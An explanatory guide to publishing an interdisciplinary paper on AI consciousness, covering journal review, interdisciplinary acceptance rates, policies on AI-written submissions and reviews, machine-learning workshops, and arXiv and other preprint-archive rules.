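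The obvious objection is that a machine could behave like a conscious being without being one. Ned Block imagined a machine that passes as intelligent by looking up stored replies to every possible conversation. Palminteri and Wu answer that nobody could physically build it, and that empirical science deals with what is physically possible. A critic could respond that language models make the worry more realistic, since they learn from enormous amounts of human writing about experience and can reproduce what people say.

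The journal received the paper on 14 April 2025, accepted it on 9 January 2026, a day after its last revision, and published it on 16 February. Acceptance took almost nine months, so the average of six weeks to a first decision is a poor guide to how long an accepted paper takes. The journal labels the paper a review article, although the abstract calls it an opinion piece. A reader who sees only the label might expect a neutral survey, but the paper argues for one side.

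Referees here could judge whether the example paper's measure resembles the ones psychologists use for human metacognition, whether the statistics support the claim, and whether a higher-order theorist would accept the interpretation. They might miss flaws in the controls that a machine-learning researcher would catch. They would also have no special competence in moral status or company policy, and would probably want those parts cut or marked as speculation. Comparing the model's reports with human ones would improve the paper's chances by making its biological relevance clear.

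Publishing in the journal costs $2,251, with 20% off for members and waivers for authors in some developing countries. Some universities have agreements that cover the charge. A philosopher with no grant would benefit from checking whether any of these apply before submitting.

### How interdisciplinary papers fare

Researchers often say that journals penalise work that crosses disciplines. Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, tested this with 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 Institute of Physics journals between 2018 and 2022. Unlike most earlier studies, theirs included decisions on rejected papers as well as accepted ones. They separately measured how many disciplines a paper's title and abstract covered and how many its references came from.

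For both measures they used the same index:

I = 1 − Σ sᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of the paper (or of its references) that belongs to discipline i, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity of disciplines i and j, which is 1 when they are the same. The sum runs over every pair. A paper wholly within one discipline scores 0, while one split evenly between two disciplines with a similarity of 0.2 scores 1 − (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.4. The score is higher when there are more disciplines, when the paper is split more evenly among them, and when they are less similar.

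An increase of one standard deviation in topic breadth was associated with a 1.2-percentage-point lower chance of acceptance, while the same increase in the breadth of a paper's references was associated with a 0.9-point higher chance. In the model that Xiang and colleagues fitted, the disadvantage of a broad topic shrinks by a little under half when a paper's references are one standard deviation broader than average, and almost disappears when they are two standard deviations broader.

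Journals that the publisher classed as interdisciplinary, or listed under several subjects, favoured both kinds of breadth. Single-discipline journals were less likely to accept papers with either kind, although their referees still liked broad references.

These results apply only loosely to AI consciousness. The publisher works mainly in the physical sciences, where few papers combine fields as distant as machine learning and ethics. Xiang and colleagues could measure only papers with a record in a public database, so the study left out many that never appeared anywhere. The associations also may not be causal, since broad papers could differ in quality. The results still give some reason to doubt that crossing disciplines rules out acceptance, and they weakly support keeping the title and abstract focused while citing widely.

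Researchers' own accounts are more negative. *Not real or too soft* (2025) surveyed software-engineering researchers, and participants said that reviewers often called their interdisciplinary work out of scope or lacked the expertise to judge it. Many of the 164 researchers in Vesma's survey had similar complaints. But when she asked authors to rate their experience of having interdisciplinary work reviewed from −5 to +5, the most common answer was +3 and the average was 1.7. A minority with very bad experiences may account for much of the field's reputation.

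### Making each claim easy to judge

Referees often know they can't assess a whole paper. Several told Vesma that they say so in their reports or in confidential notes to the editor. One physical scientist collected comments from colleagues and urged the editor to consult one of them properly, but the editor just forwarded the comments to the authors. None of the ten referees she interviewed had received formal guidance on judging interdisciplinary work.

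Authors can partly make up for this by stating their claims separately near the start and saying which depend on which. In the example paper, the experimental claim doesn't depend on the other three, the claim about consciousness depends on both the experiment and a higher-order theory, and the moral and policy claims need further premises. A referee could then approve the experiment and reject the moral conclusion without having to reject the paper.

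Authors can use the cover letter to state what expertise is needed to review each claim. If the journal lets them suggest referees, they should name people who can check the steps its usual referees would miss. For *Neuroscience of Consciousness*, that means someone who has planted patterns in language models. For a philosophy journal, it means someone who could read the experimental section alone and check whether it supports the premise. Collaborators are a poor choice, but a supporter of a rival theory can be a good one if the letter mentions the rivalry so that the editor can allow for it.

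After a decision, authors can also ask the editor which parts of the paper the referees felt able to judge. If no referee assessed the controls, acceptance isn't evidence that the controls are sound, and the authors may want to get them checked elsewhere before anyone bases a policy on the result.

The participants in *Not real or too soft* recommended a narrow focus and a lead author from the venue's field. Following this advice would produce different versions of the example paper for different journals. The versions would need to make different claims and cite each other, since journals treat undeclared duplicate publication as misconduct.

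### AI-written submissions

Editors now have more papers to screen, so they have less time for an unusual one. Josh Dahl, who manages the submission platform ScholarOne, reported in a post for The Scholarly Kitchen that journals on the platform received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Submissions to the smallest journals, those receiving fewer than 15 a quarter, rose 81%. Between 2022 and 2025, desk rejections grew by 72% while total decisions grew by 43%. Dahl says the data cannot show how much of the surge is due to AI.

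In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran 6,957 submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text an AI wrote. Submissions had risen by 42% since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and heavily AI-generated papers accounted for nearly all of the rise. Most of these papers fail, but as the blog post *time for slow philosophy* points out, 3.2% of the most heavily AI-generated ones still received a request to revise and resubmit, about a third of the usual rate. An author who can use AI to write more than three times as many papers may therefore receive more of these requests overall.

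AI has also affected refereeing. Gartenberg and colleagues found that AI-generated reviews focused more on theory and less on data than human reviews did, so a faulty control would be more likely to go unnoticed. Such reviews are suspected in philosophy too. Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* describes the case of a doctoral student who had submitted a paper to a well-known journal.

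### Should journals reject AI-written philosophy?

The journal *Ethics* restricts AI tools but does not ban them. Under its policy, reproduced in Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*, an AI cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for a paper's claims. Authors must disclose any AI-generated content and may have to trace an idea to its original human source. The editors may also prefer papers whose ideas come from the author. Referees must base their reports on their own reading and may not have an AI generate any part of them. Douglas Portmore, the editor-in-chief, wrote in the comments that he sees nothing dishonest in using ChatGPT to polish one's own sentences, even without acknowledgement.

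Schwitzgebel wants journals to go further and reject AI-written papers. He argues, in a passage quoted at length in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, that readers lack the time and expertise to evaluate every argument from scratch, so they need evidence about which ones deserve attention. Authorship by a human expert is such evidence, because experts choose words with a sensitivity that they may not notice in themselves. Approving an AI's draft is a poor substitute, since it is easy to accept wording that is only roughly right. Schwitzgebel does not object to every use of AI in philosophy.

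Dale Miller replied that the argument works for an unpublished paper found online but much less well for one in *Ethics*, where publication is already strong evidence of quality. A commenter writing as "Grumpy Logician" answered that published papers vary a lot even at top journals, so it still helps to know who wrote them. Schwitzgebel's argument is strongest when an editor has to decide whether a paper is worth refereeing, before anyone has vouched for it, and Miller's reply doesn't address that stage.

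But the editor would need to know who wrote the paper. Eli Alshanetsky objected that without a public way to check this, a ban would depend on authors' promises and editors' sense of what human prose sounds like, which favours insiders. BMJ's *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026) adds that AI detectors are unreliable and often misclassify the work of non-native English speakers. That seems too harsh on the best detector, Pangram. Gartenberg and colleagues cite an independent test in which it wrongly flagged fewer than one human text in a thousand, and according to *time for slow philosophy*, they found no sign that it flagged non-native writers' papers from before ChatGPT. Even so, they reported only overall trends and avoided judging individual papers. A detector also can't show whether the argument came from the author, which is the main concern at *Ethics*.

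In the discussion under Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?*, Daniel Greco, a philosopher who edits and referees, rejects the premise that authorship should decide the matter. He compares a good philosophy paper to a mathematical proof, which is valuable for the understanding it gives readers, whoever produced it. In the same discussion, Brian Earp, editor-in-chief of *JME Practical Bioethics*, announced a special issue on doing ethics with AI, which will consider when a journal might publish largely AI-generated work.

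### What editors report about papers on AI minds

The evidence about AI-written papers on AI minds is anecdotal. Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher and journal editor, wrote in the same Daily Nous discussion that he had suspected AI authorship in about a dozen submissions. About half of them argued that AI has built-in limits and so cannot be a knower or give testimony. Only one of the dozen seemed promising enough to send to a referee. Greco had not yet seen a paper that looked both AI-written and good. Both were describing papers they had noticed, and they might well have missed a good AI-written one.

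A count of half of a dozen papers, from one editor, is too small to support an estimate. But an editor who has seen several generic papers on whether AI can know things may be impatient with the next one, even if a human wrote it. Easwaran complained about formal machinery that the paper never used and arguments that it promised but never gave. An author can check for both problems before submitting.

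The example paper also has to quote a language model as part of its evidence. The authors should label every quotation as data, name the model and give the date, and say separately whether they used AI to write or edit the text. They should also supply the complete prompts and replies, so that a referee can check the quotations and look for hints that gave the answer away.

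## Machine-learning workshops and preprint archives

The people best able to check the example paper's experiment mostly go to machine-learning conferences. NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest, each run dozens of one-day workshops alongside their main programmes. These workshops accept short papers on unfinished work and decide quickly. Posting a preprint used to be even easier, but since 2025 several archives have restricted who can post and what they can post.

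### How a workshop works

Organisers submit a proposal to hold a workshop at a conference. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) set a limit of three pages on the topic and programme and two on the organisers. Reviewers considered whether the topic mattered to the community, why it needed a workshop now, and how much time the programme left for discussion. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals, or 22%.

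The organisers then issue their own call for papers. Authors submit through OpenReview, a website that also handles reviews. Zamzmi and colleagues advised organisers to recruit enough reviewers to give each paper three reviews. They suggested a submission deadline of 29 August and required decisions by 29 September, so an author could have an answer in a month. Most accepted papers are presented as posters, and a few authors give short talks.

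All NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival. The chairs tell organisers to discourage work that has already appeared at a machine-learning conference, so authors should present at a workshop before publishing.

Organisers can't submit papers to their own workshop, and neither can their students or postdocs. This prevents favouritism, but in a field as small as AI consciousness it would also exclude some of the people most likely to submit.

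The 22% figure measures competition among workshops. A reader who sees "NeurIPS workshop" on a CV therefore knows that the conference chose the organisers carefully, but not how selective the organisers were about papers.

### Philosophy workshops, planned and accepted

A group of philosophers and computer scientists planned a workshop for NeurIPS 2025 called *Philosophy of AI in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025). Their page listed David Chalmers among eight speakers. It invited short papers of up to four pages and full papers of up to nine. All accepted papers would be presented as posters, and nine would also get ten-minute talks. Empirical papers had to explain what their results implied for philosophical issues, which the example paper already does at length.

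The group planned another edition for ICML 2026. In the *Call for Papers* for the Philosophy of AI workshop, it promised reviewers from both philosophy and machine learning, and listed topics including tests for consciousness and whether language models could be moral patients. The workshop would have suited the example paper very well, but the call listed every date as "TBD", and the workshop does not appear on ICML's official list.

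The organisers' website had nevertheless called it an "ICML 2026 Workshop", so the similar label on the 2025 page does not prove that NeurIPS accepted the earlier edition. NeurIPS warns against unofficial workshop lists online. Authors should check that a workshop is on the conference's own list before they cut a paper to fit its page limit.

Both calls let authors choose archival or non-archival status. NeurIPS keeps workshop papers out of its proceedings, so an author who chose "archival" would need to ask where the paper would appear. That choice could rule out publishing in a journal without giving the author a NeurIPS publication.

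ICML did accept a different philosophy workshop, *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning* (2026), scheduled for 11 July 2026 in Seoul. The workshop asked for four-page papers, reviewed them double-blind and promised decisions 20 days after the deadline. It was non-archival and welcomed papers that were under review elsewhere or that a philosophy journal had recently accepted.

The workshop's listed topics included evidence, explanation and reliability, but not consciousness or moral status. The organisers still chose two related papers for their six oral presentations: "Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models" by Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, and Keshet's "Why Sampling Is Not Choosing", on agency and moral responsibility in language models. The example paper could also have fitted, as a paper about what self-reports are evidence of, but it would have needed to answer the first paper's claim that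 self-reports do not identify self-models.

The six speakers each had seven minutes to talk and shared seven minutes for questions. The poster session lasted 70 minutes, so authors who wanted criticism could expect more of it there.

### Splitting the example paper between workshops

NeurIPS 2026 will hold its workshops from 11 to 13 December in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. None of the 102 workshop titles mentions AI consciousness or AI welfare. Judging by its subtitle, "AI and the Self", in Paris, is about human identity, despite its promising title. The experiment would probably fit best at "Interpretability as a Science" in Sydney, since interpretability researchers study what goes on inside a model.

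The 2025 NeurIPS programme had a closer match, the workshop *Interpreting Cognition in Deep Learning Models*, held in San Diego on 7 December. It used ideas from cognitive science to describe the processes between a model's behaviour and its detailed mechanisms. A model's monitoring of its own state would be one such process. The 2026 list has no workshop with that title.

The authors could have split the example paper between two workshops at ICML 2026. The Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability, whose previous edition drew more than 600 people, would have suited the experiment. The Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research covered evaluations and safeguards, so it would have suited the proposed release test. Both took place on 10 July, so the authors would have had to attend separately. Neither would have been a natural place to discuss moral status.

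### What machine-learning reviewers check

Machine-learning reviewers are good at finding ordinary explanations for exciting results. The example paper reports that the model identifies its planted pattern more often than chance, but chance is a weak baseline (the result a new finding has to beat). A stronger baseline would be a second model given the same conversation but no planted pattern. If it identifies the first model's pattern just as often, the conversation probably contained clues to the answer.

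Reviewers might also ask for trials with no planted pattern, to see how often the model claims to notice one anyway. They could request the code and try the experiment on another model. The authors would need to put their most important controls in the main text, because reviewers at the Seoul workshop did not have to read supplementary material.

Machine-learning reviewers are less prepared to judge the step from behaviour to experience. An experiment may show, with every control working, that a model monitors its own state. But a laptop also monitors its battery and reports the level accurately, and few people take that as a sign of consciousness. A reviewer may have no opinion about what more is needed, or may object to the whole subject and give the experiment less attention.

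Authors also can't assume that an expert wrote the review. The AI-detection company Pangram analysed papers and reviews from ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, which makes its reviews public. According to results quoted in *Flooded Zones Part 1* (DSHR, 2026), Pangram classed 15,899 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. It found less AI involvement in the papers, classing 61% as mostly human-written.

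Pangram sells its detector, so it benefits if people think AI text is widespread. But if the detector wrongly flags about one human text in a thousand, as the independent test mentioned earlier suggests, it would have misflagged only about 70 of the roughly 70,000 reviews. The estimate covers ICLR's main conference and may not hold for workshops. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis for the Seoul workshop because it kept its reviews private.

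An AI-generated review can be correct, but if such reviews neglect data in machine learning as they did in management, the example paper's authors could leave without the check they went to the workshop for. At a poster session, they can at least ask an expert what else could explain the result.

### Symposia and archival conferences

Some AI meetings take consciousness as their main subject. AAAI, an association of AI researchers, scheduled a symposium on machine consciousness for 7 to 9 April 2026 in Burlingame, California. CIMC's *AAAI 2026 Spring Symposium* describes sessions on theory, measurement, implementation and ethics, with working groups at the end. Both the example paper's experiment and its moral argument would have fit. The announcement has no information about proceedings, so an author considering a future edition should ask whether papers count as archival.

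AISB (2026) planned a symposium on the ethics of AI consciousness research for 1–2 July. Its topics included machines that might have a moral claim to good treatment and machines that only give a convincing impression of it. The symposium would have suited a paper making a moral argument better than one reporting an experiment.

Authors who want a formal publication can try an archival conference such as AIES, which covers AI, ethics and society. It draws on computer science, philosophy, social science and law, which is close to the range the example paper needs. In 2025 it accepted 238 of 748 submissions, or 32% (AIES, 2025). Its programme committee grew from 219 people in 2024 to 690 in 2025, much faster than submissions did, so each member probably had fewer papers to review.

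CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, is also archival. It would be a better choice for a study of how people respond when a chatbot describes its own states.

NeurIPS and ICML also have tracks for position papers, where reviewers judge an argument instead of new results. Google Research (2026) listed six position papers by its researchers at ICML 2026, alongside more than 130 other accepted papers. A position paper calling for release tests could go to such a track, but it would compete with position papers from across machine learning.

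### arXiv now wants some papers reviewed first

In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section announced in *Attention Authors* that position papers and review articles must pass peer review at a journal or conference before being submitted. Previously, authors could post a position paper first and look for a publisher afterwards. Butlin and Lappas posted their principles before this rule, but a similar paper submitted to that section today would probably need to pass peer review first.

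arXiv blamed AI tools that make papers without new results quick to write. 404 Media quotes its complaint that it received hundreds of review articles a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies". Authors now have to send proof of peer review. arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules, under which moderators had made exceptions for some papers of academic interest. Its other sections may adopt the same practice if they face a similar flood.

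arXiv's rule requires acceptance by a journal or conference after peer review. Workshop acceptance is unlikely to satisfy it, because workshops review short, unfinished papers in a few weeks. For authors who need to post on arXiv, a journal, main conference or position-paper track is a safer choice.

A second restriction applies to experimental papers too. Jones (2026) reports that since 21 January 2026, a university email address has no longer been enough for a first submission. Anyone who has not already posted in the relevant arXiv section needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. The endorser confirms that the paper belongs in that section but does not review it. A machine-learning co-author with earlier arXiv papers could submit the example paper without this problem, but a philosopher working alone might have to ask a stranger for an endorsement.

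arXiv has also clarified what happens to authors who don't check AI-generated text. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section, announced a one-year ban for papers with incontrovertible evidence of this, such as invented references or a chatbot's leftover remarks to the user. 404 Media quotes Dietterich as saying that banned authors must afterwards have their papers accepted by a peer-reviewed venue before posting them. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026), in which only some authors face that condition and it typically ends after three papers.

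Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The team behind the example paper should still take the ban seriously. The paper quotes a chatbot as evidence, and a moderator skimming it could mistake an unlabelled quotation for a chatbot remark left in by accident. arXiv also typically holds all co-authors responsible, so the philosopher on the team could be suspended over an invented reference in the machine-learning section.

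### Other archives

PsyArXiv used to post papers immediately and check them later, and still did so when the pseudoscience letter appeared there in 2023. Since 19 August 2025, its moderators have approved each paper before it becomes public. They made the change after a rise in low-quality and off-topic submissions, and expect checks to take one to three days once the volume settles.

SocArXiv, a social science archive, stopped taking new papers about AI for 90 days. It made exceptions for papers that a peer-reviewed journal had accepted and, case by case, for empirical studies of AI's effects on society. The pause gave volunteers time to write the policy that SocArXiv adopted on 8 March 2026.

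That policy allows authors to use AI for translation, copy-editing and data analysis if they disclose it. It forbids them to use AI-generated text verbatim, or to "interview" a language model as if it were a person. The example paper differs because it treats the model's answers as measurements, but its authors would have to make that difference obvious. Moderators also watch for grand theories with little support and "fanciful equations", which could cause trouble for an honest author with a new mathematical theory of consciousness.

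PhilSci-Archive, which philosophers of science run for their own field, reports a sharp increase in junk submissions since language models became easy to use. Since autumn 2025, it has accepted work only from academic staff, postdocs, graduate students, authors who already have papers in the archive, and people whom one of those authors formally endorses.

### Do these rules shut out independent researchers?

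*Open Letter* (2026) is an independent researcher's own account of a complaint to arXiv about its endorsement requirement. In January, the researcher told arXiv that the requirement puts some groups at a structural disadvantage and proposed a provisional route in which arXiv itself would review newcomers' papers. After the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, arXiv replied that it could not make exceptions.

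The complaint is partly fair. A graduate student can ask a supervisor for help getting in, but a retired engineer with an equally good paper may not know any established author to ask. AI consciousness also attracts many people from outside universities, including some who know language models very well.

But the proposed remedy would give more work to people already overloaded. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the number of papers held back for closer inspection had risen even faster than rejections, and that this put a major strain on staff and volunteer moderators. Endorsement takes less of their time because it spreads the work across thousands of authors. A fairer system would need either more moderators or a way for newcomers to find endorsers without relying on personal contacts.

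Authors excluded from arXiv can still create a public record elsewhere. The open letter itself is on Zenodo, a general repository, with a date and a version number. The Stanford Digital Repository offers Stanford authors a permanent identifier for position papers that arXiv would now reject. Authors excluded from arXiv mainly lose its audience, along with some of the credibility that readers attach to its name.

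### Posting the example paper

The example paper could be an experimental report that keeps the moral conclusion to a paragraph, or a position paper arguing that companies should test every new model before release. The archives would probably treat the two versions as follows.

| Archive | As an experiment | As a position paper |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv, computer science | Yes, if the submitter has an endorsement or has posted there before | Only after a journal or conference accepts it |
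| PsyArXiv | Possibly, if it compares the model's reports with human ones | Probably off-topic |
| SocArXiv | Probably not, since it tests a model and not a social effect | Unlikely before peer review |
| PhilSci-Archive | Only if rewritten around what self-reports can show | Only if it is mainly about scientific evidence |

The experiment has the simpler route to publication. Its authors could post it on arXiv, present a four-page version at a non-archival workshop, fix any problems the reviewers found, and then submit the full paper to a journal. A preprint does not normally rule out journal submission, and PhilSci-Archive notes that most philosophy of science journals encourage authors to post one. The authors should check the workshop's anonymity rules before posting and the journal's preprint policy before submitting. They should also keep the policy recommendation out of the title so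 that a moderator doesn't mistake the experiment for a position paper.

The authors would have to choose between publishing the position paper in a journal and getting it onto arXiv quickly. If they choose a journal, they can present the argument at a non-archival workshop and put a copy on Zenodo or a university repository, but arXiv probably won't take the paper until the journal accepts it. A position-paper track might get it onto arXiv sooner, but ICML publishes its accepted position papers in the conference proceedings, so a journal would then expect a substantially different article.
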